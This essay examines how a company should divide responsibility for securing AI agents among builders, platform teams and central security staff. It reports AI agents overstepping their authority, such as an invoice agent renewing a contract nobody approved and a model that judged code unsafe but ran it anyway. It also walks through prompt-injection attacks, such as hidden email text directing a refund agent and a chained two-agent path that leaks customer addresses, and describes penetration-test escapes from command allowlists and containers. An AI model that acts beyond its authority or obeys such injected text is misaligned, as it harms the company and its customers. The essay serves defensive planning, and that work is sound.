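# Who secures AI agents: dividing responsibility between application builders and central security teams

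## AI agent applications, their weaknesses and the teams involved

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A chatbot can tell a customer how to return a broken kettle, while an agent can look up the order, write to the customer and refund the money. Companies use agents in customer service, accounting, programming and office work, and make them useful by connecting them to incoming messages, internal records and live business systems. Attackers can use those same connections. A weakness is a flaw in an agent's code, configuration, permissions, instructions or tools that an attacker could use. Someone in the company has to find it, fix it, and answer for it if it isn't fixed, but there is no settled view on who that should be.

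Some companies have not yet considered who should secure their AI agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit-led community whose lists of common software risks serve as a baseline for many security programmes. When OWASP (2025) announced a list for agents, its co-lead Keren Katz warned that companies often don't realise agents are running on their systems.

### The parts of an agent

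A hypothetical online retailer runs a refund agent that a small team in customer service built. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds.

The model, which the retailer rents from an AI company, reads text and picks the next step. The harness is the code and configuration that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. The tools are functions the agent can call to open the mailbox, query the order database or send payments. They connect to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools and data. The agent's identity is the account and credentials it uses to log in to the database. Its memory might store a note that a customer has already had two refunds this month. Many agents also have guardrails, which are filters or rules that check what goes into or comes out of a model or tool.

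Each part of an agent application has its own weaknesses. The model can mistake text from an untrusted source for an instruction. The harness can run on a machine that gives it access to far too much, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from its environment. A compromised tool can run malicious code and also feed malicious text straight into the model's reasoning, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers. An update may also give a connector that only reads records today the ability to edit them. If an attacker's email plants a false note in the agent's memory, the agent can go on acting on it long after the email is gone.

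Identity is possibly the most neglected part of agent security. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reported a survey in which four in ten companies had not worked out how their agents log in.

An agent can also do damage when every part works. OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoicing isn't interrupted. The vendor is approved and the amount is under the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to commit the company to a contract. Checking only the payment tool, or only the credentials, would reveal no problem. Ownership is hard to settle partly because the people responsible for each part may be right that their part is fine.

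### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is text that an agent should treat as data but follows as an instruction. A customer of the retailer might write that a kettle arrived broken, then add a line in white type on a white background saying that company policy has changed and that the agent should refund the customer's last ten orders to the card listed below. The model receives the retailer's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of text, and it has no dependable way to tell which words came from which source.

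Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by writing queries in a way that forces the database to treat any input as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because a language model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges. On this view, a company can make attacks rarer and less damaging but can't eliminate the risk, and it should not use a language model for a job if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

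The share of attacks that still succeed depends heavily on the model and on how hard the attacker tries. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 40 realistic tasks and 56 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with rates from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Add-on guard models gave limited protection. In *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks by the security company PromptArmor, rates varied more widely, from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 to 91.4% for Grok 4.5.

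The results of developers' own tests depend heavily on the set-up. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of attack software that an outside firm had tuned on the same 40 coding scenarios it then attacked, with 200 tries at each. With safeguards on, 12.8% of tries succeeded, and at least one try succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In a separate test of 110 web-browsing scenarios, using attacks that testers had first developed against an older model, none succeeded. Anthropic calls the coding test deliberately generous to the attacker, which is fair, because real attackers rarely get to rehearse on their target. Before Anthropic switched on its injection filter, every successful coding attack came through an older model that took over whenever a different safety filter was triggered, so that safety filter had introduced a weakness the injection filter needed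 to cover.

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a way to judge an agent without guessing at percentages. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside world

The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the outward channel delivers that data to the attacker. The theft fails if any one of these is missing. MCP makes it easy to combine all three by accident, because it encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. Researchers showed that GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports, which anyone may file, open private code repositories, and publish their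 contents.

The refund agent has all three capabilities because it reads strangers' emails, sees names, addresses and purchases, and writes back. It can also pay out money, a danger that Willison's rule doesn't quite cover because it concerns stolen data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers payments by widening the third capability to any power to "change state or communicate externally". It allows an agent no more than two of the three capabilities within a session, unless a person approves its actions or another reliable check is in place. By that standard, the refund agent should not run unsupervised.

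One complication is that the best protected agents may be getting good enough to loosen the rule. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of blog notes, discusses a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its coding agent in "auto mode", where software rather than the user vets each action. Willison would love to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation, and suggests an attack the vetting might not catch, in which an innocent-looking set-up step downloads a malicious package. Another complication is that human approval is weaker than it sounds. In a study of 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published alongside that result, a plainly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Those testers were clicking through a stream of requests,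 and a clerk who sees four large refunds a day might do much better, but the result is a reason not to rely on an approval button alone.

### The people around the refund agent

A builder is anyone who creates an agent application. Some builders are professional developers, who write code and have colleagues review it. Others are makers, employees with no developer training who assemble agents using low-code tools. For example, a customer-service manager can build a working refund agent by choosing ready-made actions from a menu. Microsoft's Defender security group notes that teams can now easily create agents without fully understanding the security implications.

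Builders usually work with shared infrastructure and tools run by a platform team. These may include the gateway through which every agent reaches its MCP servers. A central security team sets security policy, reviews systems and responds to attacks for the whole organisation, usually under a chief information security officer (CISO).

The outside vendors that supply models, tools and security products are also involved. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals, who most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came second, in-house controls third, and products made specifically for AI security last. Vendors therefore already do some of the work of securing AI, but they don't necessarily accept blame for failures.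 OpenAI's guide states that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome, a position that benefits OpenAI as a seller of models.

Now give the refund agent three weaknesses.

The first weakness is that the harness has no list of allowed tools. It accepts whatever the connected MCP servers offer, so if an update adds a function that exports the customer list, the agent can call it the same day. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory of approved capabilities and blocking new ones until an owner has reviewed them. The platform team seems like the natural owner, since one inventory could serve every agent in the company.

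The agent also logs in to the order database with a credential it shares with two reporting scripts. This credential allows its users to read and alter every order the retailer has ever taken. Anyone who hijacks the agent gets the same access, and investigators would struggle to tell the agent's actions from the scripts'. There is a good case for making the central security team responsible for this weakness, because it sets the rules on who may access what.

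Finally, no one has to approve large refunds, so the agent will pay $4,000 as readily as $40. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% could audit every action an agent took. The builders seem best placed to add an approval step, because they know what a normal refund looks like and how long a customer will wait for one.

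Each team can dispute its assignment. The platform team can argue that the builders chose to connect those servers. The security team can say that it banned shared credentials years ago and the builders used one anyway. The builders may say that a limit on payments is company policy, which they have no authority to write.

### Five duties

Part of the trouble is that "responsible" covers several jobs. There are at least five, and they can fall to different people:

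1. Finding the weakness.
2. Ranking it against everything else that needs fixing.
3. Fixing it.
4. Checking that the fix works.
5. Answering for what is left.

Dealing with the shared credential could involve nearly everyone. A scanner run by the central security team finds it. Ranking it requires both the security team, who know that attackers value customer addresses, and the builders, who know whether the agent ever needs to alter an order. The platform team issues a new, narrower credential, and the builders change the harness to use it. A tester then confirms that the agent can no longer reach the rest of the database and that refunds still work.

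The fifth duty is risk acceptance, a recorded decision by a person with authority to leave a known weakness unfixed. It may arise when the builders say a change must wait until after the Christmas rush. The decision could fall to the head of customer service, who wants the agent running, or to the CISO, who will be called if it goes wrong. This duty often ends once an ordinary flaw is repaired, but it doesn't end for prompt injection if David C is right that the risk can't be removed. OpenAI's advice to record an accountable owner for every agent makes most sense if the risk is permanent. A company that announces "developers own security" has probably assigned the third duty but may not have addressed the fifth.

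### Bugs, posture findings and alerts

The responsible person also receives different kinds of problems. Suppose the refund function mishandles a negative amount and pays out money it should have collected. A reviewer can find this bug in the code before release, and whoever maintains the code can fix it there.

A posture finding is a report that a deployed system's configuration leaves it exposed, made before anyone has seen an attack. Microsoft's Defender product checks each agent's combination of tools and settings, flags agents with both high autonomy and a high risk of prompt injection, and recommends adding human approval. All three of the refund agent's weaknesses would be posture findings. An alert is a report that an attack or suspicious act may be under way, such as the agent sending eleven refunds to the same card in four minutes. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks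 in Agentic AI* gives an example in which an agent opens a sensitive document, and security staff then investigate and restrict or disable the agent.

Responding to an alert requires someone on duty who can stop the agent and separately revoke its credentials, since a token already issued may keep working after the agent stops. Few people dispute that this is work for a security team. Teams disagree more about who should handle posture findings, because nothing bad has happened yet, the code may be good, and the person who receives the report may not control the setting that needs to change.

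### How software companies came to divide the work

Companies also had to divide security work between developers and central teams for ordinary software. When they released new versions a few times a year, a separate security team could review each one near the end, and developers fixed what it found or argued for an exception. From around 2009, the DevOps movement joined development and operations, so that the team that wrote a program also ran it and could release changes every day. This left no time for a three-week review before each release. Companies responded with DevSecOps, which spread during the 2010s, by building automated security checks into development and operation. Its best-known slogan, "shift left", means moving security work to earlier stages of development, and so towards developers. Central teams still set policy, chose scanning tools and responded to attacks.

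Agents don't fully fit this arrangement. Makers may have no release process where a check could be added, and an agent's behaviour can change when a vendor updates a tool, which won't trigger a scan if the builder hasn't written new code. The history of SQL injection also complicates the case for relying on developers to be careful. Attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and David C credits the later decline to better defaults and approaches, which came only after years of breaches.

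There are now four competing views on who should secure AI agents. The first is that builders should be responsible, because they know what the agent is for and can change it. The second is that the central security team should be, because it has the expertise and sees every agent in the company. The third is that the platform should have secure defaults, which are protective settings that apply unless someone deliberately changes them. Even a builder who doesn't know about prompt injection would then get an agent with a tool list and a payment limit. The fourth is that several parties will always be involved, so they should divide their duties in writing, as cloud providers and their customers do in shared responsibility models.

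## The case for making builders responsible

Suppose the refund agent is about to pay a customer $300. That could be a theft or a broken coffee machine, and the people most likely to know which are the few in customer service who built the agent. People who want builders to be responsible for security think a great many questions about agents are like this one. Their argument has four premises:

1. Builders know better than anyone else what the agent is meant to do.
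2. Builders can change it.
3. A weakness is cheaper to repair early, and builders are there first.
4. Whoever ships a risk should bear it, or they will ship too many.

Builders only have to be better placed to secure the agent than the alternatives, and they don't have to be security experts for that. A central team knows less about the agent, gets involved later and has to ask someone else to make the change.

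### What builders know and what they can change

An outside reviewer needs to know more about the business to judge an agent than to judge most other software. A web form that lets a stranger read the whole customer database is flawed at any company, but an agent that sends a customer's address to another company may be leaking personal data or booking a courier. OpenAI's example of the invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription supports making builders responsible. The only thing wrong was that nobody had meant the agent to sign contracts, and a scanner cannot detect that.

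Cutting permissions takes the same kind of knowledge. A security specialist can see that the refund agent's shared credential grants far too much access, but the builders know that the agent has to mark orders as refunded and never has to change a delivery address. Someone who guesses will either leave too much access in place or break refunds.

Builders can also change many of the controls themselves. They write the agent's instructions, choose its tools and decide what it reads. If the retailer wants a person to approve refunds over $200, the builders can probably add that step in an afternoon, while a central team would have to request the change and wait.

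Builders can change only part of the agent, though. The AI company controls the model, outside vendors control their own tools, and the platform team controls the machine everything runs on. The premise about knowledge is also incomplete, because builders can know what an agent is for without knowing what an attacker could make it do. The retailer's builders know that customers send photos of dented kettles, but they may never have considered that a customer could send instructions in white text on a white background.

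### Whether early repair is cheaper

"Shift left" depends heavily on the idea that flaws cost many times more to fix later. The usual figure, which people usually repeat without tracing its source, is a hundredfold increase, so a flaw that costs $100 to fix during design would cost $10,000 after release.

Much of the case for making builders responsible goes back to Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW. His *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) drew on large projects of the 1970s at companies including IBM and TRW, where fixing a mistake in the requirements after release cost up to about a hundred times as much as fixing it at the start. On smaller projects the ratio was nearer four to one. Boehm and Victor Basili repeated the hundredfold figure in 2001, but said the ratio was more like five to one for small, non-critical systems. Only the hundredfold figure became famous.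 The refund agent is a small system, so five to one would be the better guess even on Boehm's own numbers.

Another popular version of the claim cites the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, a programmer who researches the origins of software folklore, traced it to notes for an internal IBM training course and found no published study behind them.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2017), the largest modern test of whether late fixes take more effort, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. It found that resolving an issue late did not consistently or substantially take more effort than resolving it soon after it was introduced. However, the teams followed an unusually disciplined development method, which may have kept late fixes easy. More importantly for security, the study measured only the effort of resolving issues, and not any losses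 they caused in the meantime. If a thief uses an unfixed flaw to drain a company's refund account, the delay costs the company the stolen money, even if the flaw is easy to fix.

All these figures come from conventional software, so applying any of them to agents would be a mistake. It makes more sense to ask what would make a particular repair harder with time. Narrowing the shared credential might take an hour on the day the builders set it up, but if other teams attach four more scripts to it over the following year, someone has to find and change them all. By contrast, adding the missing refund limit takes about as long in October as in March, and the only cost of waiting is the money an attacker takes in the meantime. Even careful builders cannot catch every weakness before release, because a vendor's update to a tool can introduce a new one overnight. And if David C is right about prompt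 injection, nobody can fully repair it.

Even where early repair is cheaper, that doesn't settle who should do it, because a security specialist who sits in on the design meeting is also involved early. The builders' advantage is that they are at every design meeting and far outnumber security specialists.

### Making builders bear the risk

The last premise, about incentives, is probably the best of the four. In a 2006 interview, Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, summed up the DevOps attitude as "You build it, you run it." A team that gets called at night when its software fails will write more reliable software.

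Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made the general argument in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). American banks had to refund a customer who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer usually had to prove the bank wrong. By Anderson's account, American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because having to pay for fraud gave them a reason to find out which defences worked.

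Companies that build agents can easily end up in the British position. The security team gets the blame when the refund agent goes wrong in December, even though customer service got the credit for launching it in October. Blame for AI-written code already seems to fall this way. In a survey by Aikido Security, which sells security software, 53% said the security team gets the blame when such code goes wrong and 45% said the developers do, according to TechRadar's *One in five security breaches now thought to be caused by AI-written code*. Those who want builders held responsible argue that no amount of scanning will make builders care about a weakness if they don't expect to bear the consequences.

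But employees can't really bear the risk. If an attacker steals the customer list, the customers and the retailer suffer, but the retailer doesn't take the loss out of the builders' wages. It can only give the builders substitutes, such as a turn on call, time lost from other projects or their names beside the risk in a register. Anderson's banks also had departments full of people who understood fraud. Penalising builders for a danger they can't recognise will worry them without making the agent safer.

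### What the MIT experts meant by "developer"

Supporters of builder responsibility can also cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study involving 272 experts. In June 2026 NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes research and training on the identities that machines use to log in, reported that the study gave developers primary responsibility for AI security risk "with full consensus", relying on a blog post by a company called ZioSec. The experts mostly did not mean application builders such as the people who wrote the refund agent, though a reader would naturally assume they did.

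*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons and including attacks on weaknesses in AI systems. Experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and 103 claimed it for these attacks, so the number to quote for security is 103, not 272.

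For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They could give a 5 to several actors at once. "Responsible" combined three things: how far the actor ought to lead on the problem, whether it had the skills and resources, and how much it contributed to the harm. Here is roughly how the seven categories would apply to the refund agent:

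| Category in the study | Who that would be |
|---|---|
| Developer of general-purpose AI | The AI company that made the model |
| Developer of specialised AI | A firm selling a ready-made refund agent, if the retailer had bought one |
| Deployer | The retailer |
| Infrastructure provider | The cloud company that hosts the agent |
| Governance actor | Regulators and standards bodies |
| User | A clerk who works with the agent |
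| Affected stakeholder | A customer whose order the agent handles |

The developers who scored highest were the makers of general-purpose models, whom the public summary, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, calls "frontier developers". Their median score was 4 or 5 on nearly all 24 risks, and governance actors scored about as high. The examples of specialised developers in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Developer (Specialized AI)* are companies such as Aidoc, which makes AI for radiology, and Zest AI, which makes it for credit decisions, so the refund team does not fit that category well. The customer-service team, the platform team and the CISO would all fall under "deployer". The experts never had to choose between them, so the study does not support putting builders ahead of a central team.

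One expert on the panel objected to "the consensus view that Model Developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities", arguing that the weakness lies in the whole system rather than in the model, so whoever deploys the system has to manage it. That seems right for the refund agent, because the AI company didn't give it the credential that can rewrite every order. The panel may have leaned towards holding model makers responsible partly because more than two-thirds of the members who gave an employer worked at universities or other research organisations. They know a lot about AI risk, but few are likely to have divided up security work inside a shop.

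An expert writing about privacy argued that "responsibility should track control over exposure", and listed the controls a deployer holds, including the choice of vendors, what the system logs, how long it keeps data and who has access. This partly supports making builders responsible, but the expert was describing a whole company. Within the retailer, builders hold only some of these controls. They may choose what the agent logs, while the security team probably sets the rules on access and someone in purchasing signs with the vendors.

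Saeri and colleagues also warn that responsibility spread over many actors can end up belonging to no one. People who want builders named as the owners share this concern.

### Two penetration tests by IBM Research

There is some direct evidence on whether builders manage to secure their agents. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. These products were developed under formal reviews and stricter coding standards than most open-source projects have, so their developers had a better chance than most of getting security right.

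One product was an assistant for programmers who use GitHub, a site where software teams store code and track bug reports. When a developer tags a bug report, the assistant's agents read the report, its comments and a copy of the code, then suggest where the bug is. If the team has switched on editing, other agents write a fix for a developer to approve. The testers received the application's code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a copy of the system to attack, separate from the live service. They thought a determined outsider could have worked out much the same information without this help, but more slowly.

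Anyone who could file a bug report could plant instructions in it and wait for a developer to add the tag. When the report contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the report as correct, so an attacker could invent an error and steer the assistant towards a harmful fix. Because the assistant also replied in detail when an attack failed, an attacker could refine the wording on a private project before trying it on the real target.

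The assistant could run a restricted set of commands, which the testers used to run whatever they liked on the machine behind it. From there they connected to their own server. They also reached cloud storage holding copies of other customers' code, because the company had not properly isolated the assistant's container, the walled-off space where a program is supposed to run.

The other product let users of an AI service design chatbot agents from a library of tools and publish them at a public web address. The testers played an ordinary user building an agent. The platform allowed users to run their own Python code, so that alone wasn't a break-in, but the code had too much access. It could contact any address on the internet and find security certificates and details of the company's internal services. Files could also persist between sessions, so one user might find another's data. The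 model identified the code the testers requested as potentially unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let users run code without involving the model.

### What the development teams had relied on

Afterwards, Eykholt and colleagues asked the development teams how they had been protecting their products. The teams' answers are the most useful part of the paper because they reflected assumptions that were reasonable for ordinary software.

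The GitHub assistant's team relied on the user's approval. It said that a developer who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But GitHub shows the developer a formatted version of the bug report, while the assistant read the raw text, where an attacker can put instructions that don't appear on the formatted page. In Anthropic's study of approval requests, most testers let a dangerous command through, but they could at least see the command. A developer tagging a bug report didn't have that chance, and was also agreeing to actions that the agent hadn't yet chosen.

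The same team used pattern matching to keep the assistant's commands safe. It built a list of permitted commands from those the assistant used most in benchmark tests, leaving out any it considered dangerous. But some ordinary-looking commands have little-known features that can start other programs. The software also skipped the check for forbidden commands once a command matched the permitted list, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. A better list would have helped, but anyone writing a fixed list has to anticipate every way of writing a command, and an attacker can get an agent to keep trying new ones.

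This failure bears on the claim that builders know best. The team understood the agent's purpose and accurately listed the commands it needed, but didn't know, as an attacker would, what else those commands could do.

Finally, the team trusted the company's existing cloud security, which had protected other applications without trouble. Its monitoring looked for suspicious behaviour, such as traffic from an unfamiliar outside address. The agent's actions came from a trusted service inside the company, so they didn't look suspicious. Eykholt and colleagues compare a hijacked agent to an insider controlled by an outsider. The company also didn't always record the agent's steps, which would have made it hard to work out afterwards what had happened.

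The chatbot platform's designers saw it as a playground, so they imposed few restrictions and assumed users would add safeguards before putting an agent to serious use. This made builders responsible for security. But even an expert builder couldn't restrict the container's internet access or delete the previous user's files, and someone who had just picked some tools from a menu would have had no reason to suspect these weaknesses.

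Two cases are too few to show how common such weaknesses are. IBM's team tests systems regularly, and Eykholt and colleagues don't explain why their paper features these two. Both products also ran code, which makes a break-in much more serious than it would be for an agent that can only look up orders and send refunds. The tests do show that formal review and professional developers are not enough to guarantee basic protections. Eykholt and colleagues go further and conclude that agents now require more expertise than typical developers have, which is why they want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two products, though it fits the details of both.

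### How engineers treat security when AI writes the code

A small study suggests that knowledge is only part of the problem, though the developers IBM met may simply not have known enough. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them use an AI coding assistant on tasks where security mattered. They studied code that AI writes rather than applications with an AI agent inside them, but the study is still relevant because a developer may well ask a coding assistant to write an agent's harness.

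The researchers recruited the engineers between November 2025 and January 2026, partly by asking participants to suggest others. They chose some who had started work before AI assistants were common, some who had adopted them mid-career and some who had always had them. In sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, each engineer talked about security in everyday work, then thought aloud while doing a coding task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model.

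None of the engineers in the coding sessions mentioned security in their first instruction to the assistant, not even those who had explained the relevant danger to the interviewer a few minutes earlier. They asked for working code, got code that appeared to work, and left security for the review. Bappy and colleagues describe this as a shift from preventing flaws to reacting to them. Reviews come late, when engineers are short of time, and engineers apply them less consistently. The participants also trusted routine code and security-critical code about equally. Experience made no reliable difference, so a company can't solve the problem by giving sensitive work to its most experienced engineers.

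Responsibility can get lost without anyone refusing it when the assistant doesn't add protections unless asked, the engineer expects to deal with them later, and the organisation has no rule about who checks what. Some of the engineers had invented their own precautions, such as restricting what the assistant could do, keeping a template of security instructions or asking at the end whether any security problems remained. These worked when people used them, but neither the tools nor the employers supported them, so they depended on each engineer remembering.

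We can't tell how common any of this is from fifteen people, some of whom were recruited through one another. A newer model might also add more protections without being asked. That would improve the code, but it wouldn't change the engineers' habit of not asking for protections, which was the more worrying finding.

### The builders' reply

Those who want builders to be responsible can accept nearly all of this evidence and still keep their conclusion. When programmers wrote database queries that were open to SQL injection, companies gave them better tools for writing queries rather than taking that work away from them. If agent builders are making similar mistakes, the answer is to train and equip them properly.

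Some evidence suggests that this can work. Bappy and colleagues discuss two earlier pieces of research. In an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, developers often accepted insecure suggestions from an AI, but did so less when they received security prompts and guidelines. Ortloff and colleagues found that over about a decade ordinary computer users adopted many of the experts' habits, such as logging in with a second code. Better design and rules from institutions accounted for much of that change. Bappy and colleagues blame the way companies design and adopt coding assistants more than ignorance or carelessness, and call for changes to tools, training and organisational practice.

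Training looks like the weaker half of the reply. The engineers who had just described a vulnerability and then failed to ask for protection against it needed a reminder at the right moment, such as a template that already includes the security requirements, more than a course on vulnerabilities. Training might have helped the GitHub assistant's team more, since they seem not to have known what their permitted commands could do, but it would not have helped a user of the chatbot platform.

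Better tools are more promising, but somebody has to make and maintain them, and it would be wasteful for every team of builders to design its own sandbox. Builders can fairly be asked to use a sandbox that others run, but it's harder to see why they should be responsible when it fails. So the reply makes a good case for leaving builders in charge of decisions that depend on an agent's purpose, such as what it may refund and which records it needs, but not for leaving everything else to them.

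The IBM tests provide one good argument against moving the whole responsibility away from builders. The company's existing monitoring had protected other applications, but it raised no alarm when it monitored the hijacked assistant. It had no information about the assistant's job, so it treated commands run by a trusted service as normal. Anyone trying to detect the next hijacking will need a description of what the agent is supposed to do, and the builders are the people who can write one.

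## The case for making the central security team responsible

Even if builders know best what an agent is for, they may not be the right people to decide whether it is safe. The refund agent's builders promised it by October, believe it works, and will have to spend their own time fixing any problem they find, whereas the central security team has no launch date to meet. Supporters of central responsibility add that a company should pool its security expertise because such expertise is scarce. They also point out that a team looking after only one agent won't see attacks that pass through several, and that during an attack somebody has to be able to watch the agent and cut off its access at once.

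### Independence and expertise

Accountants have long separated duties, so the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also approve the payment, even if everyone trusts the clerk. This helps prevent fraud, and it also catches honest mistakes, because people who got something wrong out of ignorance will usually miss it when they check their own work. The team behind the GitHub assistant that IBM Research tested thought the assistant's permitted commands were harmless. If that team had also written the security tests, it would probably have tested only for the dangers it had already thought of.

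Independence is only a reason for someone else to look for weaknesses and check the repairs, though. Builders can still make the repairs, and a colleague from another product team could check them. The stronger reason to choose the central team is that it knows more about attacks. *Start Secure and Stay Secure on your AI Agent Journey* (Zou, 2025) announced Microsoft's security features for agents, which were intended for security administrators and analysts because many builders know little about security. A company has far fewer security specialists than builders, so it can't put one in every team. On a central team, a specialist who finds white text in an email to the refund agent can then check every other agent that reads email.

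The specialists do have to know about agents, or their monitoring may miss a hijacking, as it did with the GitHub assistant.

### An attack path through two agents

Suppose the retailer follows Meta's Rule of Two. The builders change the refund agent so that a clerk must approve every refund and reply. The agent still reads customers' emails and order records and writes a case note about each complaint, but it can't send anything outside the company by itself.

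The warehouse has a delivery agent, built by different people. Every night it reads the new case notes, looks up addresses and emails couriers to arrange collections. It handles private data and writes to outsiders, but it reads only the company's own records, so its builders don't think of it as exposed to untrusted content. Each agent appears to have only two of the three dangerous capabilities, so someone reviewing either one alone could reasonably approve it.

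An attacker could use them together like this:

1. The attacker emails customer service about a broken kettle, with hidden text that tells the refund agent to add a sentence to its case note.
2. The refund agent writes that the courier needs the addresses of all customers with open returns, and gives an email address for them.
3. A clerk approves the $40 refund, which looks ordinary, and doesn't read the note.
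4. That night the delivery agent reads the note, takes it for an instruction from a colleague and emails the addresses to the attacker.

Under a strict reading of Meta's rule, writing a case note could count as changing state, so the refund agent should have failed its review. I suspect most reviewers would pass it anyway, since only staff are supposed to read the notes, and customer service may not know that the warehouse has an agent that reads them too.

 

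To find this path, someone has to know which agents write to the case notes and which read them. The central team is well placed to do this because it can look at both departments. Zou describes a Defender feature that traces how a weak spot in one agent could expose other systems. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate issued jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that compromised behaviour in one component can spread to others. HCAMag's *New report warns of rising risks in multi-agent AI deployments* covers a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, which says that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together.

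However, a central team can see only its own company's agents. If the delivery agent belonged to the courier, the retailer's security team could see no more of it than the builders could. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, covers this kind of deployment across organisational boundaries.

### From inventory to revocation

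Microsoft sells tools for central control and documents them closely, so assume that the retailer runs the refund agent on Microsoft's systems.

The security team starts with an inventory, because it can't review an agent it doesn't know about. Without one, Microsoft argues, the team can't tell which agents are active, who created them or whether anyone has approved them. Microsoft's registry lists agents with their data sources and permissions, and flags those whose creators have left the company. In May 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced previews of tools that find agents in Amazon's and Google's clouds, and on employees' Windows computers, starting with a personal assistant called OpenClaw. The registry still omits draft agents unless someone made them in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code tool, so the team wouldn't see a draft refund agent in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers.

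Registration attaches a person to each entry. Microsoft requires every agent identity to have a sponsor, who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it. An owner, who manages the agent's settings and credentials, is optional. The head of customer service could sponsor the refund agent, and one of the builders could own it. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, a sponsor can disable an agent but can't switch it back on. That seems sensible because it lets the people closest to the business stop an agent quickly but not restart a compromised one.

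The sponsor field may not show who is really responsible for an agent, though. If someone creates an agent without choosing a sponsor, the system can assign that person automatically. An agent can also have up to 100 sponsors, and if the refund agent had that many, no one would effectively be accountable for it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that unclear ownership slows incident response because investigators can't tell whether an agent is misbehaving or doing what someone configured it to do.

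The next step is review before release, when the builders ask to publish the agent and an administrator approves or rejects it. A useful review of the refund agent would compare its permissions with its job, test it with malicious emails and check which other agents read its notes. An administrator who only glances at the permissions screen can finish in a minute, but would miss the attack through the warehouse.

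The team also gives the agent its own identity to replace the credential it shares with the reporting scripts. Microsoft creates each identity from a blueprint, a template that can pass permissions to every agent made from it. Microsoft advises administrators to list only the essential permissions, because a broader setting automatically gives agents any permission later added to the blueprint, and one careless change could affect all of them. Central policies can also block all agents, allow only chosen ones, or block those that show signs of compromise.

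Once the agent is running, the team monitors it. Microsoft's identity service looks for anomalies such as a spike in sign-ins or access to an unfamiliar resource. That might catch a hijacked refund agent exploring the payroll system, but it would probably miss the delivery agent's email, because that agent normally looks up addresses and emails couriers. Microsoft says Defender can also inspect prompts, tool calls and tool responses, and block a risky action before it happens, but someone still has to specify which couriers the retailer uses.

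The last step is revocation. Administrators can disable one agent, a blueprint and every agent made from it, or all agents in the company. No team of builders could disable every agent in the company, and this may be the best argument for central control. Revocation works only if the agents' identities are managed centrally. If the refund agent still logs in to the order database with a shared password, disabling its Microsoft identity won't change that password. Blocking a Foundry agent in the Microsoft 365 admin centre also has a limited effect, because it removes the agent only from Copilot Chat. A refund agent that works from a mailbox could keep working.

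### Surveys of visibility and control

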